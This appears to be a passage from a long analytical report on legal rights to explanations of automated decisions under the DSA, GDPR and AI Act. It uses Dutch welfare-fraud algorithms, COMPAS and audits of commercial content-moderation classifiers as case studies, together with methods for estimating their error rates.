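Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform's statement of reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this phrase comes with no benchmark, so platforms decide for themselves how much detail is enough. But Article 17 also requires the statement to reasonably allow the user to pursue the available remedies, so a reason too vague to contest should not comply.

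A platform therefore has to disclose that it used a classifier, but the list does not specifically require the score, the threshold or the words that raised the score. Article 17 has no separate exception for trade secrets. A platform could argue that giving details of its classifier goes beyond what is reasonably possible, but it would struggle to argue the same about the rule it applied or its reading of the post.

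Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported content can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must give reasons for its decision on the complaint, and qualified staff must supervise that decision, which cannot be made by automated means alone. The original removal can still be fully automatic. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

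### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

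Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how the data is processed. They can request this information at any time, unlike a statement of reasons under the DSA. Closing an account that someone relies on for income might be significant enough for this right to apply, but removing a single comment usually would not be.

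An organisation might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve every score. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

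The judgment concerned two separate companies, but similar reasoning could apply to a fraud classifier whose flags officials nearly always accept. Such a high acceptance rate makes it harder for the organisation to show that people make the decisions.

### What a sufficient explanation contains

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

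When an Austrian court asked what the company had to disclose, the court's expert recommended disclosing CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also recommended disclosing a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

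The CJEU held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of how it was made and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

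For a case like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a company accepts customers with at least 50 points and uses this invented formula:

points = 40 + 3 × years at current address − 15 × unpaid bills

A customer with five years at her address and one unpaid bill scores 40 points, so the company refuses her. Without the bill, she would have scored 55. If the bill belongs to someone else, she knows from this explanation what to contest.

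She would also have qualified, with 52 points, if she had lived at her address for nine years. Both explanations are correct, but a company that mentions only the bill hides that it penalises people who have moved recently. The CJEU did not say how many alternatives a company must give or who should choose them.

A list of attributions would not necessarily identify what would have changed the result, as the "Greens are vermin" example showed. To find that out, the company has to run the altered data through its model.

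The words "actually applied" also make the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter. If a company explains a decision with a simpler model that imitates the real one, the explanation may describe a procedure the company never used. The judgment does not discuss such imitations, but they seem hard to reconcile with its wording.

### Trade secrets and who can check

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. Under the judgment, a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

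CK is thus entitled to an explanation she can understand, but not automatically to everything she would need to verify it. A regulator or judge may have to compare the explanation with the formula for her, which protects her only if they have the time and expertise. In her case, the Austrian court had to appoint an expert to work out what information was missing.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

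Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI as well as fully automated ones. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must provide these explanations even if another company built the system.

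The right applies only to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and not to all of them. The annex, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also lists credit scoring, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but does not list content moderation. A benefits agency might argue that a classifier which only selects claims for investigation does not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

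It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so deployers can argue that the right does not cover any systems yet.

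A transitional rule in the same amending law supports the deployers. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the chapter's starting date only if their design changes significantly after that date. On this reading, no system in use today would be covered before December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefit claimant may therefore have to rely on the GDPR or national law for several more years.

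Article 86 has no test of its own for trade secrets, though it allows exceptions under EU or national law. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, interprets Article 86 more strictly, as requiring explanations that let consumers effectively challenge a decision. Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR is that a deployer cannot avoid it by showing that an employee made the final decision.

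### One removal, three notices

Suppose a user writes "At last night's meeting, my neighbour called refugees vermin and nobody objected." A classifier flags the post as hateful, and the platform removes it. The platform could send her any of these invented notices:

- **Generic:** "Your post violates our community guidelines."
- **Highlighted:** the same sentence, followed by her post with "refugees" and "vermin" highlighted.
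- **Specific:** "Your post breaks rule 4.2, which bans comparing refugees to animals. We understood you to be calling refugees vermin. Quoting such language to criticise it is allowed. An automated system found and removed the post without human review. You can complain within six months."

Because the notice is generic, she has to guess which rule the platform applied. She can insist that the post is harmless, but she might guess wrong and use her complaint to deny harassing her neighbour when the platform had applied a different rule.

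From the highlights, she can guess that the problem is hate speech, but not whether the platform bans the word "vermin" altogether or thinks she was using it herself. The specific notice makes the mistake clear, so she can reply that she was quoting her neighbour to criticise him and that rule 4.2 allows this. The reviewer then has one question to settle. Only this notice comes close to meeting the requirements of Article 17.

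Highlights alone are not enough to produce such a notice. The system also has to record who the target is, what the post says about the target and whether the author endorses it. The tags in the Snapchat experiment covered only the first two.

The specific notice could help her even if it did not describe what drove the classifier's score. For example, a language model might have written the notice after the removal, when the classifier had responded only to the word "vermin". Her complaint would still depend on whether the post breaks rule 4.2. But if the classifier regularly removes posts in which refugees describe abuse they have received, a well-written justification for each removal would hide the pattern. Detecting the pattern requires faithful attributions or tests on many posts, which a single user can't carry out.

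### What platforms report

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database, without the posts themselves. Ranucci and colleagues describe a form with 35 fields. In one, the platform chooses a single category from a list of seventeen. Fourteen name a kind of harm or illegal content, such as violence or scams, and the other three are catch-alls. Two optional fields allow more detail about the category, but platforms seldom use them.

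Kaushal and colleagues estimated in 2024 that over 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms instead of a law. The form records the ground for the decision separately from the category, so a platform can cite its terms as the ground and still select "violence" as the category. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many statements use the catch-all category for breaches of terms, though Ranucci and colleagues sometimes treat it that way.

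Other evidence still suggests that the reasons contain little detail. Kaushal and colleagues also found that the free-text explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated. In a 2026 study, Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the minimum category label. The notices sent to users may be more informative, since they can refer to the post, but nobody can check this from the database.

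Two earlier studies tried to connect statements of reasons with the rules behind them. Aspromonte and colleagues (2024) used language models to explain statements with passages from the platform's terms. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) linked TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses and annotated 100 of the statements by hand. They concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often broad, and many were catch-alls. Matching a statement to a clause afterwards can show which clause might justify a removal, but not which one the platform applied.

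Ranucci and colleagues examined whether the seventeen categories fit the platforms' rules. They split 447 policy documents from 31 services into passages and had GPT-4.1 assign categories to each passage. Of its 6,225 assignments, 21.4% went to the catch-all category for breaches of terms.

The classifier was unreliable. On 75 passages labelled by one of the researchers, its precision was 0.298 and its recall 0.425. Its precision for the catch-all category was 0.12, so the 21.4% is weak evidence of how many rules belong there. Some of the disagreements may also be errors in the labels, since the researcher was the only annotator and had no formal legal training.

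The form itself is better evidence, and anyone can read it. The catch-all category's subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and goods that a platform does not allow, all of which overlap with other categories. Every breach of a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, so both labels can be true, and the form gives no rule for choosing between them. The form also has no category for rules that don't concern harm, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity.

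Ranucci and colleagues recommend adding a mandatory field for the kind of rule enforced, adding categories for particular types of service, clarifying the subcategories and making the optional fields mandatory. These changes would make the database more useful to researchers, but they would help the woman who wrote the refugee post only if the platform also told her, in its notice, which clause it applied and how it interpreted her words.

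The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* dates a meeting with large platforms and national regulators to 2 December 2026. The participants discussed category labels, data quality and inconsistencies in reporting. They said they were committed to cooperating, but the account mentions no new fields, deadlines or other decisions.

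### Whether reasons change what people do next

Platforms may also benefit from giving reasons if users then break fewer rules. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and compared what users did after removals with and without an explanation. Explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed. Explanations written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those posted by bots.

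The study did not randomly assign explanations, so moderators may have explained removals mainly to users who seemed willing to learn, or in communities whose rules were easier to follow. The results also may not apply to a company enforcing one policy on millions of people, because they come from Reddit before 2020, where volunteer moderators enforced each community's own rules.

Fewer removals could also mean that users had learned to avoid detection. The main objection to detailed reasons, and to readable models, is that they help abusers do this. For example, an abuser who knows which word triggered the classifier can misspell it.

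How much an explanation helps abusers evade the classifier depends on the kind of detail it gives. Naming a published rule and the platform's reading of the post reveals almost nothing about the classifier. Highlighted words reveal more, and an exact score reveals more still, because an abuser can see whether each change brings the post closer to the threshold. Even without an explanation, an abuser can delete one word at a time from a 20-word post and see which version stays up. That takes at most 20 attempts, though the platform may notice them and suspend the account. Highlights would save the abuser most of that work and risk.

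A platform can therefore tell everyone which clause it applied and on what facts, and keep scores and word-level evidence for regulators and auditors. Under the DSA's exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, a platform does not owe reasons to some of the people most likely to run such tests systematically. The objection is stronger for a chatbot's safeguards against biological weapons, because a company cannot take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it, whereas users can report a hateful post that the classifier misses and the platform can remove it.

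## Fraud detection that officials could not explain

An organisation can explain a decision only if it knows the reasons and is willing to share them. Several Dutch public bodies that used classifiers to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud failed to meet one or both of these conditions. Judges, auditors, regulators and journalists later examined the systems, so there is good evidence of what the lack of explanations prevented. A flag could lead to demands for bank statements or a home visit. It did not in itself stop a payment, but a family could lose its benefits over a small mistake in the paperwork.

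### A risk model that the court never saw

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system that linked the files of different agencies to find benefit and tax fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including data on people's work, taxes, housing, debts and education. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside these categories.

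A foundation linked the files, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model had flagged, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided which of them warranted a risk report. The participating agencies could use a report for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a report. They could ask to see the register of reports, but only if they suspected they might be in it.

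In court, the State described the model as a simple decision tree with indicators, links and a cut-off point. The model gave each indicator points, with more for rarer ones. But rarity alone is not evidence of fraud. If 1% of honest households and 1% of dishonest ones rent several garages, the indicator is rare but does not help tell them apart. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the indicators, but did not show the court how.

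The State kept the model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. As a result, a person could not contest the reasons for a report. The court could not assess whether the model linked fraud to poverty or a migration background. This was a concern because SyRI had run only in neighbourhoods that the authorities considered problem areas. The court also could not judge whether the agencies needed to share so much data, because that depended on how the model used it.

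The court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. Secrecy was a major reason, but the court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project. It did not decide whether SyRI had discriminated or flagged the wrong people, because it lacked the information to do so. It accepted that governments may use risk profiles, and left open whether other safeguards could make up for a secret model. The claimants won the case without learning which indicators SyRI used. The court refused to order the State to disclose the models from two projects, partly because the claimants could seek them in an administrative court.

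### A more permissive ruling in Wisconsin

Four years earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the method behind it was undisclosed. The score came from COMPAS, the commercial tool discussed above, which predicts whether someone will reoffend. An investigator can check a fraud classifier's flag against bank statements because the fraud would already have happened, but a judge passing sentence has no comparable evidence to check a prediction against.

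Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the information used to produce the scores, because it came from his own answers and public records. It also accepted that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

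The court did rule that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include a score to warn the judge that the weighting is secret, that the scores rely on data about groups, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too highly. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount one such study, in which ProPublica found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label and then not reoffend. The warning may make a judge more careful, but she still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

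The facts of the two cases explain part of the difference. Loomis knew his scores and the answers behind them, while someone flagged by SyRI might not know that a report existed. The courts also disagreed about secret weights. The Wisconsin court considered warnings and a limited role for the score sufficient protection, whereas the Dutch court wanted insight into the model or safeguards that made up for the lack of it. Loomis could check the inputs, but that would not reveal a score that was wrong because of the weights.

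### The childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority used a risk classification model to select applications, which officials then reviewed by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The regulator started investigating after a tip in April 2017 and reported in July 2020. It found that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive options were available, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The case also concerned data on dual nationality that the tax authority should have deleted by January 2014, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

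According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had scored them that way. They could look for errors in a file, but could not see that nationality had contributed to its selection for review.

Parliament also had incomplete information. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer discusses another indicator related to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which earlier letters had not explicitly addressed. An adult with a recently issued number has probably immigrated. The tax authority did not adopt a privacy impact assessment for the model until March 2021, although it had used the model to select applications since at least 2014.

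A faithful explanation would probably have exposed the discrimination sooner. A parent who learned that her nationality had raised her score could have complained before the regulator received its first tip. But an explanation would have done little about the debts. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, describes an all-or-nothing approach in which parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. If a family received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid €300 of its own contribution, the tax authority could reclaim all of it, even if it had fully explained why the model selected the family. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes evictions, mental health problems and divorces among the families affected.

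It is also unclear how much of the affair was due to the model, since Braun and colleagues note that officials selected parents in other ways too. The tax authority also discriminated through written instructions. In 2022, the regulator fined it again, over a separate list of suspected fraudsters. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found instructions telling staff to use nationality and appearance to judge whether someone might be a fraud risk. These instructions were easy to understand, and following them caused the harm.

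### Rotterdam's model, taken apart

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The model took 315 inputs for each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 each year.

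*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that nobody could trace how the developers had settled ethical questions. Recipients called in for an interview could not tell whether the model had selected them, because the city also chose people at random and through themed investigations.

People disagree about whether she needs to know. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021), a set of answers to parliamentary questions, the junior minister Wiersma argued that someone selected by a risk profile is in much the same position as someone selected at random. In either case, the check ends once the documents show that the person is entitled to the benefit. This argument is reasonable for a single check but weaker if a model keeps selecting the same kinds of people for investigation.

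The municipality of Nissewaard had hired the company Totta Data Lab to profile its welfare recipients. The research organisation TNO found that it was hard to verify whether the company met the legal requirements, and that the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard then stopped using it. When a program's results vary like this, even an accurate explanation of one score may no longer apply when someone runs the same data again.

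Rotterdam eventually gave its model and code to Braun and colleagues, who were working for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts in a file whose source code contained the real records, without names. The most detailed outside analysis of a welfare fraud model therefore relied partly on data that the city had released by accident.

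The journalists compared groups in the real data, then changed one characteristic for everyone and kept the rest the same. In the real data, parents were over-represented among the top tenth of scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Changing only gender had a larger effect, making women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group.

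Language had a larger effect. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. One input recorded the language a person spoke. Many people had the code "0" for this input, and the city admitted it did not know what the code meant. People with that code were over-represented among those with high scores.

The model was also weak, performing only 50% better than random selection according to internal documents. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had some irregularity. If the comparison refers to precision, about 32% of the model's flags were correct, and investigating the highest-scoring tenth of recipients would have found only 15% of all irregularities. Age was by far the most important input, yet the training data contained 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have contained about 880.

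Secrecy kept residents from discovering these problems, but the city could have found them. Its code included a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, which the city confirmed it had not used. The audit office found that Rotterdam also did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The city says that other internal tests did reveal bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before suspending the model.

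Braun and colleagues could not test whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men, because they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules. Amsterdam later provided that information for its own model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check screened new welfare applications in Amsterdam for ones that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how hard the city tried to be open and fair. The model had only 15 inputs, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the contributions. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

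Before the pilot, the city tested the model on past applications. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application was much more likely to get a flag than a Dutch one. Yet when the model did flag someone, it was wrong more often if that person was Dutch. Both facts can be true because the share of applications labelled as deserving investigation differed, at about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones according to the figures in the table. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows the connection:

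f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

If the model had a recall of 50% and a precision of two thirds for both groups, the false positive rate at these values of p would still be about 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. The formula shows that an imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures at once when p differs. This is a weaker claim than Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together.

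The values of p are uncertain because the labels came from caseworkers, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's "correct" flags were also mistakes, and the table understates the bias against those applicants.

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. In training, it gave more weight to past suspicious applications from people with Western nationalities and unproblematic ones from people with non-Western nationalities, and less weight to the other past cases. Before this change, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the shares were nearly equal in the city's tests, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had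 grown.

From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted to investigate less and find more problems, but the number of investigations rose and the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients under the old process. If 7% was close to the true rate, and the scores were accurate for a training set in which half the cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that a recipient did. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

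It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The model's curves show how each input affects the score, but not whether the caseworkers' labels were right or how the new applicants differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the pilot that would help rule it out. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

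Accounts of why the project ended differ. Lighthouse Reports attributes the city's decision, announced in November 2023, to the pilot's results. Openresearch.Amsterdam, a research site covering the project, describes those results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the decision to concerns in the city council. Lighthouse Reports published the counts of correct and incorrect flags that support its account, but the city ran the tests for the journalists and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The council's concerns were similar to those of the Participatieraad, a body representing welfare recipients, which had objected to possible bias and to the use of personal data. More testing might have settled the objection about bias, but the objection about personal data was about whether the city should profile applicants at all.

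## Measuring the errors of a deployed classifier

Lighthouse Reports could judge Amsterdam's fraud model because the city had counted the model's correct and incorrect flags. Without such counts, there are three ways to find out how often a deployed classifier is wrong. Outsiders can send it test inputs whose labels they know. Someone with access to the real traffic can label a random sample. The operator can use records it keeps, such as the appeals it has granted.

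### Sending test inputs from outside

Several technology companies sell moderation as a service. A website sends in a comment and gets back scores for different kinds of harm, and an auditor can do the same with test sentences. Hartmann and colleagues audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective by sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

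The study used four datasets, each with roughly equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. The hate is mostly explicit in Civil Comments, which contains long comments, and HateXplain, which contains short posts. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs. For example, one ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

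In each cell of the table, the first number is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful texts the service missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
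| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

Every service missed more hate in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. (OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably too low. The paper also reports an accuracy of 70.3%, which in a balanced test would mean a miss rate of about 54%.) Google missed little explicit hate, but only because it flagged most texts. On ToxiGen, its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

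The choice of dataset affects measured error rates as much as the choice of service. Amazon's low error rates on Civil Comments may not reflect its performance on new text. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, who audited four of these services earlier in *Watching the Watchers*, suspected that Amazon had trained its classifier on this data. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published Civil Comments, and Perspective had an AUC of 0.97 on it and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

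### Which words led to the errors

To find out whether the services react to the mere mention of a group, Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. They used 34 pairs of terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and measured

difference = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term

A negative difference means the marginalised term raised the score. For "gay", the average difference was −0.24. With a difference of that size, a harmless sentence that scored 0.35 with "straight" would score 0.59 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on all the services, while terms for Latin American and Asian people had little effect or lowered them. Effects were generally larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum.

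The services' training data may explain this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of these neutral identity terms were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on similar data would learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate speech.

The researchers also calculated Shapley values for the words in texts that the services had misclassified, replacing missing words with a mask symbol, and averaged the results over similar words. "Gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google, 26 of the top 50 word groups were identity terms. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the score and so contributed to missed hate.

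Shapley values do not show whether removing a word would have cleared the flag, as the "Greens are vermin" example showed. The swaps are stronger evidence of this because they measure how a specific change affects the score. The researchers also explained only the errors, so the results can't show how often the same words contributed to correct flags.

Finally, two of the researchers sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 missed texts by the apparent reason for the error. Depending on the service:

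- 6% to 27% of the false positives were neutral sentences that mentioned a group
- 6% to 9% were counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate
- up to 10% were slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed
- 19% to 28% of the missed texts were implicit hate

These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. If 9% of a service's false positives are counter-speech, the service might be flagging most counter-speech or very little of it, depending on how much the datasets contain. HateCheck measures the share of counter-speech flagged more directly, because it has a fixed set of counter-speech cases. Some of the errors may be labelling mistakes in the datasets. The researchers judged 2% to 13% of the "false positives" to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of the "missed" texts to be harmless.

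### What outside queries leave open

A balanced test is a poor guide to a classifier's precision in use. Perspective flagged 79.1% of the hateful texts from Civil Comments and 3.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 96% if half of all texts are hateful. If 0.7% are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, the same rates give a precision of 14%.

The websites that buy these services choose their own thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen but had an AUC of 0.83 there, so a lower threshold would have caught much more. An audit of the service cannot measure the errors on any particular website, because those also depend on the website's users, threshold and reviewers.

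Auditors who can only send queries can show that the word "gay" raises the score, but they can only infer why. They may not know which model they tested, since three of the five providers disclosed no date for theirs. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments within a few months and got consistent results, but those results are now two years old, and the providers may have changed their models since. Repeating the audit takes time, since Perspective accepted one query per second and computing its Shapley values took two weeks of continuous requests.

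### Why precision is cheap to estimate and recall is expensive

A random sample of real traffic avoids the problem of artificial test data. To estimate precision, reviewers label a random sample of the flagged posts. If 800 out of 1,000 turn out to be harmful, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. For 1,000 posts, this margin is never larger than about 3.1 points.

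Recall also depends on the harmful posts that the classifier missed, which are scattered among many more harmless ones. Suppose a platform has correctly removed 20,000 harmful posts and left 10 million posts up, of which 0.1% are harmful. If reviewers label a random 10,000 of the posts left up, they will find about ten harmful ones and learn little from the other 9,990 except that harm is rare.

A count of ten has a 95% interval of about 5 to 18, so the platform may have missed between 5,000 and 18,000 harmful posts. Estimated recall is 20,000 out of 30,000, or 67%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 80%.

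Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many labels. Labelling 10,000 posts takes 50 hours at 18 seconds per post, the time the Snapchat moderators needed. Labelling that many in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 1,200 hours, with only one reviewer per post.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose stratified sampling to reduce this cost. The platform uses a classifier's scores to divide the posts into groups, or strata, and samples more heavily where it expects to find harm. It then scales each group's result back up to the group's real size:

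missed posts ≈ Σ Nₖ × hₖ / nₖ

Here Nₖ is the number of posts in group k, nₖ is the number labelled, and hₖ is the number of labelled posts that are harmful.

Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million posts scored just below the threshold, and these contain 8,000 of the 10,000 missed posts. The platform labels 2,000 posts from this group and 8,000 from the rest. The standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 1,800 missed posts, compared with about 3,200 for a simple random sample of 10,000 posts. A simple random sample would need about 31,000 labels to match the lower error.

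The scaling keeps the estimate unbiased even if the scores are poor, although poor scores would reduce the labelling only slightly. Without the scaling, harmful posts would be over-represented, as in the Mastodon dataset. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Each harmful post that reviewers find there represents 1,225 others, so a single disputed label noticeably changes the result.

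Wei and colleagues also point out that prevalence and recall are connected. If a platform publishes the prevalence of harmful posts, an outsider can multiply it by the total number of posts to get the number of harmful ones, then divide the number of correct removals by that figure to get recall. But the prevalence has to cover the same posts as the removals. Facebook has calculated its published prevalence from a sample of content that people saw, so a popular post counts more than one nobody read, whereas a count of removed posts weights them equally.

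Every sampling method depends on accurate labels. If a platform's policy team misunderstands its own rule on reclaimed slurs, the classifier and the reviewers who check it may both apply the wrong interpretation. The sample will then show high precision, no matter how many posts it includes.

### Appeals as a minimum number of errors

Users decide whether to appeal the removal of their posts, so appeals can reveal errors that a platform's own sample missed. Appeals are a poor basis for estimating how many errors there are, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone whose post is removed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that appeals can still set a minimum. All three authors work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

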